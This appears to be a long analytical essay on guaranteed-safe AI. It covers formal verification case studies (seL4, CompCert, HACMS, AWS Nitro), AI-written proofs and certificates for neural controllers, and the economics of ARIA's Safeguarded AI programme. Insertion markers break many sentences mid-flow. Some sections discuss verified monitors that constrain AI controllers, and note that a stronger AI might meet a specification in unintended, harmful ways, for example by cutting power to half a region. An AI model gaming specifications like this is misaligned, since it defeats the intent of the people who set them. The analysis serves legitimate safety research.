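A partial guarantee could be worse than none if it leads people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. This can happen with today's AI systems and ordinary accidents. An operator might lay off the engineers who supervise a grid controller because the controller has been certified, then learn too late that the proof did not cover a common equipment fault.

Safety engineers already know a version of this problem from safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) warns of "paper safety", in which the safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that merely confirms what its writers wanted to show. It argues that safety cases should draw on risk management from the start of development until the system is retired. A machine-checked proof is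 harder to write carelessly than a report, but writing its world model and specification can still become the same kind of exercise.

An invented example shows how this could push the payoff below zero. Suppose operators already use AI controllers at ten low-risk sites, each with expected accident losses of 0.5 units. They keep AI out of ten high-risk sites, where each controller would earn 1 unit but cause expected losses of 3. A proof prevents a share s of the losses at every site. It saves 5s units at the low-risk sites, while each high-risk site that adopts AI gains

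1 − 3 · (1 − s),

which is positive only if s is above two-thirds. Operators who understand the proof will wait until then. But suppose instead that the certificate itself persuades them, so that two high-risk sites adopt AI for every ten percentage points of s, until all ten have done so at 50 per cent.

| Losses the proof prevents | Operators trust the certificate too much | Operators know what the proof covers | As before, but the tools also help attackers |
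|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| 30% | −5.1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 50% | −2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 60% | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 80% | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 100% | 15 | 15 | 12 |

With overtrusting operators, the curve falls to its lowest point at about 29 per cent, returns to zero at 57 per cent and then rises to 15 units, whereas with well-informed operators the same research never does harm. Suppose the programme has a 25 per cent chance of achieving nothing, a 50 per cent chance of stopping at 30 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of full success. Its expected value is 1.2 units if operators trust the certificate too much and 4.5 if they don't. Explaining the proof's limits would therefore add 3.3 units, more than the programme is worth without the explanation.

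The last column adds a different harm, which better-informed operators can't prevent. Verification tools can help attackers, because a search for a proof may instead uncover a way to break the system. A defender would repair the flaw, but an attacker could run the same search on another company's software and exploit what it found. Omohundro himself argued that powerful AI systems could use formal models to search for vulnerabilities in anything built without a proof. In the example, this harm is 3 units and occurs when the tools are released, on the assumption that attackers can use them at once while defenders need years to replace old systems.

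Omohundro expects the move to provably safe technology to be very hard and says it may involve great loss of life as attackers target older systems. He attributes this danger to increasingly powerful adversaries, not the verification tools, so it would be a reason to make the move faster. Whether the tools do net harm depends on how much they add to what attackers could already do and on whether defenders get them first.

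An AI system that quickly writes correct code would help developers build safeguards, but it would also help them build the more powerful AI that the guarantees are supposed to restrain. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training the proof-writing system only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a theorem-prover. This would limit what the system could do in the outside world, but not what people could do with its code and proofs.

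The deployment proposals address false assurance more directly. Operators would monitor the world model, keep a trustworthy backup controller, and let an approval expire unless the system passed verification again. These precautions make a partial guarantee much less likely to replace other protections. But if a funder stops paying halfway, the tools and certificates will still be in use, and the money for monitoring may be gone. That makes the option to stop funding worth less than it is in bets whose worst payoff is zero.

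## What partly verified software has delivered

Several teams have verified part of a working computer system and then put the system into service or let experts attack it. Their experience is evidence about what a partial guarantee is worth. The benefit has depended more on which part they verified than on how much.

### A kernel proved down to its source code

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware, so one bug in it can undermine everything else on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) present what they believe is the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel always follows its specification. Their kernel, seL4, has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

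The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. An abstract specification of 4,900 lines defines what each request to the kernel should do. A more detailed specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C program is the version people use. The team proved that the detailed specification never does anything the abstract one rules out, and then proved the same of the C program and the detailed specification. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel can't crash, get stuck in an endless loop or be compromised by a buffer overflow, however malicious the programs running on it are.

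The team assumed that the hardware, the assembly code and the management of the processor's caches were correct. They also trusted the compiler, which translates C into instructions for the processor, and the 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, counts 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified, or about 86 per cent.

Building the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years and its proof took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into general tools and 11 into proof work specific to seL4. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of this kind to need about 8 person-years including its proof, twice the standard estimate for a conventional kernel with no proof.

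The work exposed bugs long before the proof was complete. In the first stage, which took 8 person-years, the team made about 500 changes to the two specifications, roughly half of them related to bugs in the design. In the second stage, which took less than 3 person-years, the team found 144 bugs in the C code, in addition to 16 already found through student projects and a port to another processor. (Heiser (2009), one of the developers, puts the project's total at about 460.) The rate rose from roughly 30 bugs per person-year in the first stage to at least 48 in the second.

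If the money had run out after the first stage, the team would have had a much better design, but also a C program with 144 undiscovered bugs, many of which could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. Only the finished proof allowed other people to build on the kernel without worrying about such bugs. The project therefore had both a graduated payoff in bugs found and a nearly all-or-nothing payoff in assurance.

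Even the finished proof was later extended. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, adds proofs that seL4 enforces its access controls and that the binary code, which the processor runs, matches the C program. The blog microkerneldude explains that the second proof removes the risk from a faulty or compromised compiler.

### Bugs at the edge of the proof

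The original seL4 proof assumed that the GCC compiler was correct, but GCC had bugs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs, since a difference meant that at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC, although nobody showed that any of the GCC bugs affected seL4.

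One of the 11 was CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program should. Csmith still found bugs that made it silently produce wrong code. Six such bugs were in the front end, which first processes the source program and was not covered by the proof. In one case, a compiled function compared −1 with a number that could only be 0 or 1 and got the answer wrong.

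Two more bugs came from CompCert's mathematical description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The next tool in the chain rejected the oversized numbers, so these bugs did not silently produce a faulty program. In guaranteed-safe AI terms, they were errors in the world model, whereas the front-end bugs were outside the guarantee.

Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle end, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster, of every compiler they tested except CompCert, which they tested for about six years of processor time. The middle end accounted for 49 of the 79 bugs they reported in GCC (62 per cent) and 75 of the 202 in LLVM, another widely used compiler (37 per cent). A proof that covered only this stage and eliminated all its bugs would have removed that share of the reported bugs from each compiler. The proof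 may not be the only reason CompCert's middle end had no known bugs, because CompCert also optimises less than GCC and so has fewer opportunities to go wrong.

CompCert's developer responded by verifying more of the front end, but later versions added new features and new gaps. Support for a larger integer type brought "a bunch of nasty missing cases" in which the compiler stopped with an internal error, according to a reply to *Trust, But Verify*, a blog post by Csmith co-creator Regehr. Stopping this way is a nuisance for a programmer, but much safer than producing the wrong program.

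A similar pattern appears in distributed systems, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and must agree on changes to it. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes whose developers had verified the protocols for keeping the copies consistent. They spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for protocol bugs, but found none. They did find 16 bugs elsewhere:

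| Where the bugs lay | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verified protocol** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Unverified layer connecting the verified code to the network and disk** | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| **Specification** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Verification tools** | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Verdi's connecting layer treated each read from the network as a client's whole request, so the server crashed when only part of one arrived. Another bug let a client hide a second command inside a request, which made the server give wrong answers to later requests. The protocol was correct, but that did not protect users from either bug.

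The bugs in IronFleet weakened its guarantee, though they did not make its servers fail. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that prevents a repeated request from being carried out twice, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew the specification did not cover this. Another bug, which was harder to defend, let a build tool report success for any program if the prover crashed, even a program that asserted something false.

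Most of these faults were in interface components of only a few hundred lines, which makes them a good target for testing. Fonseca and colleagues' tests of the interfaces and tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its connecting layer. This fits the idea that benefit rises with the share of a system that is verified, but three prototypes are too few to establish a trend.

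They also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems in practical use. Only 12 of about 550 bugs were in the protocols, while about 70 per cent were in data storage and management tools. Perfect proofs of the protocols would have prevented about 2 per cent of the reported bugs, compared with 62 per cent for a proof of GCC's middle end. A protocol bug may do more damage than most, but a team that wants fewer failures overall should probably verify the storage code first.

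In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list discussion of these findings, Jones (2017) objects that verified software should be compared with software checked by other techniques for the same money. Neither study answers this question about where to spend the next pound. The 16 bugs found in seL4's C code before the proof were discovered through ordinary use, so nobody knows how many of the other 144 a determined testing campaign would have caught with 3 person-years of work.

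### Walls around unverified code

Verdi's servers crashed because the verified code depended on the unverified layer. DARPA, the American defence research agency, tried to prevent this kind of dependence in its HACMS programme, which ARIA has since used as a precedent for its own programme. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the work on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two people.

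Before the researchers changed anything, DARPA gave a "red team" of professional hackers six weeks with the vehicles' source code and documentation. The red team could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and take over the controls.

In the first phase, which lasted 18 months, the researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, including its flight control and communications, in a language that prevents memory errors. The new software had about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved that the whole system was free of memory errors, that it ignored any message that was malformed or came from an unauthorised sender, and that every valid message would eventually reach the motor controller. The red team had another six weeks to attack the quadcopter and failed to break in.

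The second phase is more informative about partial verification. The researchers added an unverified camera application, running on Linux, to the quadcopter because designers can rarely replace all the software on a real vehicle. They used seL4 to isolate the application from the verified code that handled security and communication with the ground. Boeing's engineers arranged the helicopter's software similarly.

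This time the red team started inside the Linux part with full administrator rights. In one test, it attacked the quadcopter from on board during a flight. The attack destroyed the camera application but did not affect any function needed for flight. The red team could not get out of the Linux part or disrupt either vehicle. In the third phase, the researchers gave the helicopter a verified "geofence", which overrides other commands to keep the aircraft within a set area. Neither a maintenance worker who loaded malicious software nor a camera that arrived with it already installed could make the helicopter leave that area.

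The last section's example of a system with ten ways in assumed that defenders must close each one separately. But in HACMS, seL4 blocked the route from Linux to the flight controls, however many flaws Linux had. Verifying this boundary was far more useful than verifying the same number of lines inside the camera application would have been.

The results have some weaknesses as evidence. The original quadcopter had no security, and its new design rejected unauthorised messages, which would have helped even without a proof. Fisher and colleagues do not separate the effect of the proofs from that of the redesign. The first phase excluded attacks on the hardware and attacks that needed physical access to the quadcopter, and radio jamming could still stop messages from reaching it. A more capable attacker might also succeed where skilled people failed for six weeks. None of the three properties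 proved in the first phase implies that the quadcopter will stay in the air.

Amazon now uses the same approach commercially. Its cloud service runs different customers' programs on one physical machine, each inside a virtual machine that should be invisible to the others. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi announces a small verified component that all access to customers' data must pass through. Amazon released it in June 2026 and offers it on every virtual machine that uses its Graviton5 processor.

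Amazon's engineers proved that the component keeps each customer's data private and safe from tampering, and that it has no memory errors or other runtime errors. These proofs cover only the core operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. The engineers wrote the component in Rust, and the proofs assume that the Rust compiler and the processor are correct. Amazon plans to extend the proofs to the component's other major parts.

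The team's 2025 announcement, *Nitro Isolation Engine*, puts the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines, more than the original seL4 proof. Much of this describes the processor, the code and the required security properties, according to *Isabelle/HOL*, an Amazon article about the proof assistant both projects used.

Amazon's announcement gives no figures for the cost of the proofs, the bugs they uncovered or their effect on speed. InfoQ (2026) reports that in a six-month trial Honeycomb, a software company, measured 36 per cent more work per processor core than on the previous generation. That gain presumably comes from the new chip rather than the proofs, but it suggests that the verified component does not slow customers down enough to matter. The security benefit is harder to measure, because breaches that a proof prevents cannot be counted. Still, Amazon has decided that a guarantee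 with acknowledged gaps is worth building and selling.

### The cost of covering more

Fisher and colleagues also compiled the reported costs of several verified systems. These figures all predate AI systems that could write proofs at any scale, so they may overstate what similar work would cost now.

| System | Lines of code and proof | Person-years | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **seL4 kernel** | 10,000 of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 | 227 processor cycles to pass a message, against 206 for an unverified rival |
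| **CompCert compiler** | 42,000 in all | 3 | Its programs run 12% slower than GCC's at a common optimisation setting |
| **FSCQ file system** | 24,000 in all | Under 5 | 80% of the speed of a simple unverified file system |
| **CertiKOS hypervisor**, which runs virtual machines | 2,000 of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 | Less than twice as slow on most tests |
| **RockSalt**, which isolates code in a web browser | 100 of code, 10,000 of proof | Under 2 | Faster than Google's equivalent |
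| **Nucleus**, which reclaims unused memory | 6,000 in all | 0.75 | "Competitive" |
| **Quark web browser** | 5,500 in all | 0.5 | 24% overhead |

Even without the nine person-years spent on general tools, seL4 took more than four times as much work as CompCert, although both are good enough for practical use. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons. The specification for a compiler fits in one sentence, that it must preserve the meaning of the source program, whereas a kernel needs a long one. A compiler also works in separate steps that a team can verify one by one, while the parts of a kernel depend heavily on one another. When a system is more modular, the payoff from verifying it can track the money spent more closely.

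Apart from seL4 and CompCert, the systems in the table are research prototypes, and many lack features that users would expect. Half a person-year was enough to prove something about a web browser, but apparently few people would choose to use that browser. The commercial payoff may therefore start much later than the technical one.

Teams can also spread a weaker guarantee over much more code. Facebook's tool INFER checks millions of lines for only two kinds of error, and it processes a programmer's change in less than ten minutes. This is an especially clear example of a graduated payoff, since each change it checks is a little safer whatever happens to the rest. But it would do little against an attacker looking for any other kind of flaw.

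### Projects that nobody finished

All the systems in the table reached a publishable result. Teams that give up usually publish less, so the table is weak evidence of a new project's chance of success. If two teams gave up halfway for every one that finished, for example, the cost per finished system, including the abandoned projects, would be double the published figure.

Some failed attempts were documented. Klein and colleagues date the first serious attempts to verify a kernel to the late 1970s. One team, at the University of California, Los Angeles, finished 90 per cent of its specification but only 20 per cent of its proofs in five person-years, and the simplifications it made for the proofs slowed its kernel about tenfold. The Provably Secure Operating System project, from the same period, never produced a substantial proof about its code. Two later projects, VFiasco and Robin, produced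 a precise model of much of C++ but did not verify a substantial part of a kernel.

These projects produced useful knowledge but no verified kernel. Other teams reused or drew on the design method of the Provably Secure Operating System for at least three later secure systems. The Los Angeles team found that most of the proof effort went into invariants, which are conditions that must stay true whatever the kernel does, and the seL4 team found the same thirty years later. But a funder in 1980 would have had to be very patient to count this knowledge as a success.

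Selection in which projects get published distorts estimates of the odds of success more than estimates of the payoff curve. CompCert's record indicates what a verified middle end is worth to someone who has one, regardless of how many other teams failed to build one. But the published cases are least reliable as evidence about the low end of the curve, where projects stopped early and left behind tools that nobody used.

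Funders also select projects that look likely to succeed. According to Fisher and colleagues, the existence of seL4 and CompCert was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS. In Kremer's terms, other people had already raised two of the components close to their maximum, so DARPA's money could have a large and fairly quick effect. A programme that had to begin by inventing seL4 would have looked much worse after three 18-month phases. Funders of guaranteed-safe AI are probably closer to that starting point, at least for world models and specifications of harm.

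### What carries over to AI systems

In all these projects, people could state mathematically what the software should do, although seL4's specification ran to thousands of lines. For example, CompCert must preserve a program's meaning, and a geofence must keep an aircraft inside an area on a map. Even so, IronFleet's specification allowed duplicated requests, and CompCert's description of a processor omitted a limit. A world model and specification for a power grid would have to cover far more, so such gaps seem likely to be more common and harder to notice.

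The teams also designed the software to be easy to verify. Fisher and colleagues list "Don't verify existing code artefacts" first among their lessons, and Amazon's engineers followed the same principle, according to the PLDI conference tutorial *Deep dive into the AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (2026). None of these systems contains a neural network. Training does not structure a network to make proofs easier, so verifying one afterwards is more like verifying existing code, which Fisher and colleagues advise against.

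Frequent change would be another difficulty. The seL4 team could adjust its proof for a simple new feature in less than a week of one person's work. But one redesign that altered less than 5 per cent of the code broke so many invariants that repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17 per cent of the original effort. Retraining a neural network can change all its parameters. If a proof relied on the network's internal details, people might have to redo it from scratch after each retraining, unless the search for it were automatic.

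The arrangement in HACMS may carry over better than the proofs. Engineers could run a neural network that controls a power grid behind a verified boundary, like the camera application. A small verified monitor would block any command that took the equipment outside set limits, much as the geofence overrides the helicopter's other software. Existing methods could probably verify the boundary and the monitor's code. Choosing the limits would be harder, because a helicopter's position shows at once whether it has left its area, whereas a grid can be heading for a blackout while every reading is still within its normal range.

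## How far AI-written proofs and verified AI controllers have got

Writing seL4's proof by hand took about 20 person-years. AI systems now write longer proofs in days, so that figure is a poor guide to how much work the next verified program will take. This progress could spread steadily from small programs to grid controllers and then to general-purpose AI, which would favour a graduated payoff. It could also stall wherever people don't know how to write the world model and the specification.

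### Programs written together with their proofs

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write a program together with a machine-checked proof that it meets a given specification. One task asks for a function that adds two numbers written as lists of 0s and 1s. The specification requires the result to be another such list whose value equals the sum. The model can use any method of addition, and it can change its program to make the proof easier. Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that it does no harm if the model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

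The benchmark started with 12,504 specifications, of which 10,868 passed the quality checks: 2,334 in the proof language Dafny, 2,166 in Verus, which is for Rust programs, and 6,368 in Lean. Off-the-shelf models solved 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Automatic solvers handle many proof steps in Dafny and Verus, whereas a model using Lean has to construct more of the proof itself, which probably explains part of the gap. The models had five attempts at most tasks and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. Most tasks needed only one function.

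Models have improved quickly on DafnyBench, an older test in which the program is already written and the model only has to supply the missing hints that let Dafny complete the proof. Bursuc and colleagues report a rise from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year, but the 96 per cent counts every task that at least one of several models solved, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). The best single model solved about 89 per cent, which still cuts the failure rate by about two-thirds, from 32 to 11 per cent.

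*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test that uses real software, in which many functions depend on one another. It draws on 43 code repositories, 30 in Python and 13 in languages designed for verification. Translated into Lean, they yield 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. Four configurations of leading models were tested, and all could run Lean's tools as they worked. The best configuration completed 27 repositories when it had to write both the code and the proofs. Every configuration failed on the same ten repositories, even when it was given working code and had to write only the proofs.

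A repository counts as complete only if the agent proves every specification. Ye and colleagues chose this all-or-nothing score because one unproved specification can leave room for a bug, and because easy specifications would inflate a partial score. It can also make steady progress look like a breakthrough. The average repository has 63 specifications. If an agent had the same independent chance of proving each one, small gains in reliability would have a large effect on the score:

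| Chance of proving each specification | Chance of completing a 63-specification repository |
|---|---|
| 95% | 4% |
| 99% | 53% |
| 99.9% | 94% |

On this simple model, the best agent's result corresponds to about 99.3 per cent reliability on each specification, and slightly higher reliability would finish most of the remaining repositories. But the actual failures cluster in particular repositories, which the model doesn't account for, and on the hardest ones the best agent proved no specifications. Ye and colleagues found that agents tried to prove each specification separately when they needed to build a library of reusable intermediate results. On the harder repositories, agents also rewrote code in ways that broke proofs elsewhere. Some of the remaining tasks may therefore need a different approach as well as fewer mistakes.

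### Proofs about software that people already use

The largest body of AI-written proofs about software comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude, and Theorem, a verification company. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to check for crashes. Claude turned each test into a specification that had to hold for every permitted input.

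EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library. They guarantee that for any input under 64 MB, the program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee holds within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Because Claude worked on compiled code, a compiler bug of the kind that Csmith found cannot make the program behave differently from what was proved. But the proofs don't cover the same library compiled for another kind of processor, or programs that run several threads at once.

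Claude's proofs about open-source software total 180 million lines, according to Smith's (2026) *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, according to the Ukrainian news report *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* (РБК-Україна), so one proof that a library won't crash is longer than the whole seL4 proof. Length is a poor measure of assurance, because the seL4 proof established that the kernel always does what its specification requires, whereas an image decoder could be proved not to crash and still produce the wrong picture.

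The bugs found along the way are a more useful measure. РБК-Україна reports that Claude found hundreds, some of which had survived years of testing. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of nearly 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude also repaired faults and wrote new proofs for the corrected code. This is relevant to the concern about frequent changes raised in the last section, because a team that can regenerate a proof automatically doesn't need to spend a person-year fixing it.

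AI has saved very different amounts of human work on different projects. A June presentation by Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, describes how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial contracts. A borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to shared data. With Claude's help, Sergey produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days, which would have taken an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled the routine cases and repairs, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

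Theorem's *lf-lean* reports a much larger saving on a translation task. The task was to translate all 1,276 statements in a logic textbook into Lean and prove the translations faithful. AI models using Theorem's scaffold did 97 per cent of this unaided. People then spent about two person-days solving six very hard statements, after which the models finished the rest. Theorem estimates that people would have needed about two and three-quarter years to do it all. Theorem is estimating the value of its own product, and the two days don't include building the tools. The six hard statements apparently kept the models from finishing about thirty others, a small example of Kremer's point about complementary parts.

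### Machine-checked mathematics

The most striking results are in mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results whose arguments came from an AI system, although the company's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs in Lean. In September 2026 OpenAI said its technology had also been key to a breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026).

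Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude took 11 days to produce a complete machine-checked version of a known proof. Mathematicians had begun formalising the theorem together in 2024. Claude's version is 13 million lines of Lean, but according to a technical note by Anthropic, it is not yet in a form that Lean's community library would accept. This makes it hard for other mathematicians to build on, so it may contribute less to shared tools than its size suggests.

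In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that dates from 1859. He had worked with Claude for about six weeks, and the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative reviewed the code and said the next day that they were confident in it, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. Lean's proof checker is a small program. People have written versions of it in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

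The checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean. People still have to check that this is the statement they care about and that any ordinary-language explanation matches the code. Hansen's preprint *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), which *ProofStudio* (2026) cites, warns that a Lean check of an AI system's translation does not guarantee that the ordinary-language proof is correct. Understanding a proof takes even longer. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Associated Press that he did not yet understand the Riemann proof, although he thought it would very likely satisfy him.

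For the Riemann Hypothesis, people need to read only a short statement and the definitions it uses, not the other 17 million lines. A grid controller has no such short statement, because its world model has to describe the grid.

### Certificates for neural controllers

A neural network that controls equipment makes a new decision every second or so, and a safety guarantee has to cover every possible sequence of decisions. Instead of checking each sequence, engineers can look for a certificate, a function of the system's state whose properties imply safety.

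Let x be the distance of a grid's frequency from its target, in tenths of a hertz. Without control, x grows by 10 per cent each second. A battery pushes back in proportion to x, but it can't push by more than 0.3, and each second also brings a shock d:

next x = 1.1x + u(x) + d

u(x) = 0.3 − r(0.6x + 0.3) + r(0.6x − 0.3)

Here r(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so the controller u is a neural network with two neurons. It produces a push of −0.6x until the battery reaches its limit.

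A Lyapunov function shows that a system settles at its target. The function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. When there are no shocks, x² has these properties for any deviation x smaller than 3, so the frequency returns to its target from any of these deviations. Beyond 3, the deviation grows faster than the battery can correct it.

A barrier certificate shows that a system never crosses a set boundary. Suppose no shock is larger than 0.1 and the frequency starts within 2 of its target. In the worst case the next deviation is 1.1 × 2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 2, so the frequency always stays within 2 of its target. The controller's output consists of three straight segments that meet at −0.5 and 0.5, so a verifier can cover every possible value of x by checking the worst case on each segment.

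The strength of the guarantee depends on the largest shock in the world model:

| Largest shock | Largest starting deviation the guarantee covers |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.0 |
| 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 |
| More than 0.25 | None |

The guarantee weakens steadily at first, then disappears once a run of the worst shocks can drive the frequency away from any starting point. Better data about shocks would have some value over most of this range, but a small modelling error near 0.25 could invalidate the whole certificate.

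A probabilistic certificate can account for how unlikely such a run of shocks may be. It uses a function that is never negative, is at least 1 in every blackout state and never rises on average from one second to the next. The chance of ever reaching a blackout is then at most the function's value at the start. If that value is 0.0001, the verifier has proved that the chance is at most 1 in 10,000, provided the world model's probabilities are right.

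A certificate can also be reused when the controller changes. In the example, the barrier at 2 works for any network that keeps 1.1x + u(x) between −1.9 and 1.9 whenever x is between −2 and 2. After retraining the network, engineers could keep the certificate and recheck only that condition.

Size is the main difficulty. Each neuron of this kind is either on or off, so a network with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about a million for 20 neurons and 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. A verifier can rule out many combinations at once by bounding the network's output over a whole region. If the bound is too loose, it has to divide the region and try again, and the work can still grow very quickly. The certificate also becomes harder to find. In the one-variable example, a line at 2 was enough, but a regional grid has far too many variables for anyone to guess a suitable function.

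The learned certificates that Ammann favours for ARIA's programme address this second problem. Engineers train another neural network to serve as the certificate, and a verifier searches for any state in which it breaks the rules. Each counterexample goes into the next round of training. A network that satisfies the rules at a million sampled states can still break them at states in between, so there is no guarantee until the verifier has covered the whole region. Until then, the engineers have a well-tested controller and a list of its failures. In Ammann's plan, the programme would develop this approach, so it is at a much earlier stage than the software proofs, which already cover libraries in daily use.

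### The specification as the bottleneck

Even if AI systems get better at writing proofs, someone still has to decide what to prove. If an operator asks for a controller that never lets the voltage drop below a set level, one that disconnects half the region every evening might satisfy the request. A stronger AI system is, if anything, more likely to find such a solution, because it searches more thoroughly for a program it can prove correct.

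Milder versions of this problem have already appeared in the benchmarks. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their translated specifications, they found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. Some had lost conditions in translation, and in others the human authors had left out part of what they meant. In Vero, agents sometimes replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. This is good engineering if the specifications are complete, but if the original was complicated for an unspecified reason, such as speed, the agent has removed something people wanted.

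AI systems can help with some of these errors. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program could meet a specification, or that the reference code was wrong. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. But while an agent can prove that a specification contradicts itself, it can't prove that the specification fails to describe what people want, because that isn't a mathematical question. The order to keep the voltage up is consistent, so an agent could not prove anything wrong with it.

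Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to the specification as proofs become automatic, and Ammann likewise writes that trust will concentrate in specifications and their assumptions. Further progress on proofs would then save less time, as an invented example shows. Suppose people spend 20 days writing and checking a component's specification and 80 days on its proof. Cutting the proof work to a tenth reduces the total from 100 days to 28. A second tenfold cut saves only another 7.2 days and leaves 0.8 days of proof work. Cutting the specification work by 10 per cent would then save two days, more than eliminating the remaining proof work.

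Much of the recent progress has come in areas where the specification was easy to produce. Almost everyone agrees that a library shouldn't crash, and Claude could use existing fuzz tests to see where to apply that rule. In Theorem's project, the original textbook determined what counted as a correct translation, so nobody had to define it for each of the 1,276 statements. Mathematicians have also had centuries to settle their definitions. Ordinary software is harder to specify, as Metz explains in *Cyber Defence*, because someone must first set out how an application should behave, and its designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use it.

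A specification for a power grid is even harder to write, because it has to state who loses power first in an emergency and how much risk is acceptable. Ammann's plan includes research on how the people affected could deliberate over such choices. An AI system could draft the options and work out their consequences, but someone with authority would still have to choose. For a general-purpose AI system, people would have to make such choices about every serious harm it might cause.

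### From software to general-purpose AI

These kinds of system can be placed on a rough scale, according to how much of the world a proof has to describe:

| What the proof covers | What people must specify | Value measured so far |
|---|---|---|
| A single function | A few conditions | High success rates on tests, at least in Dafny |
| An existing library | That it must not crash | Hundreds of reported bugs, including some that had escaped years of testing |
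| A whole repository | Dozens of linked conditions | 27 of 43 test repositories completed |
| A grid controller containing a neural network | A model of the grid and acceptable risks | None; Ammann projects benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year for uses such as grid balancing |
| A general-purpose AI system | A model of its effects on the world and a definition of harm | None |

The first three rows look like a graduated payoff, and money and computing power seem to bring fairly steady progress in them. But the test scores in the first and third rows measure ability, not benefit. A completed test repository protects nobody until someone puts the code into service, so the bugs found in real libraries are still the strongest evidence of value.

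Success in these rows is only weak evidence about the last two. Faster proof search would help to verify a grid controller once engineers had a sound world model, but it wouldn't supply measurements of rare equipment failures or settle which blackouts are acceptable. Those measurements and standards could improve gradually, one battery site or region at a time, without any single breakthrough. General-purpose AI is different because its effects have no natural boundary, and nobody has yet written even a crude specification of harm that could be improved in this way.

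## How ARIA and other funders have treated the bet

In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had cancelled an £18m machine-learning award, nearly a third of the £59m for its Safeguarded AI programme, because it expected AI companies to develop many of the same abilities anyway. Six months later it changed the programme's aim. ARIA made both decisions in response to changes in the full programme's prospects, but they are consistent with more than one payoff curve.

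### Three demonstrations and three objections

ARIA expects each of its programmes to change what people think is possible or valuable, to have the potential for massive social and economic returns, and to be unlikely to succeed without ARIA. The last condition is a test of marginal value. Dalrymple built his 2024 plan around three objections and a demonstration to answer each:

| Objection | Demonstration | What would count as success |
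|---|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | A platform for models, specifications and proof-checking | Experts who aren't mathematicians can model their own systems, and the models fit together, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model changes demand in a grid model |
| Training an AI system that provably meets a specification would not be economically competitive | AI systems trained so that a verifier can certify them | In simulation, a learned controller has proven limits on its risk and beats uncertified rivals on both performance and resilience |
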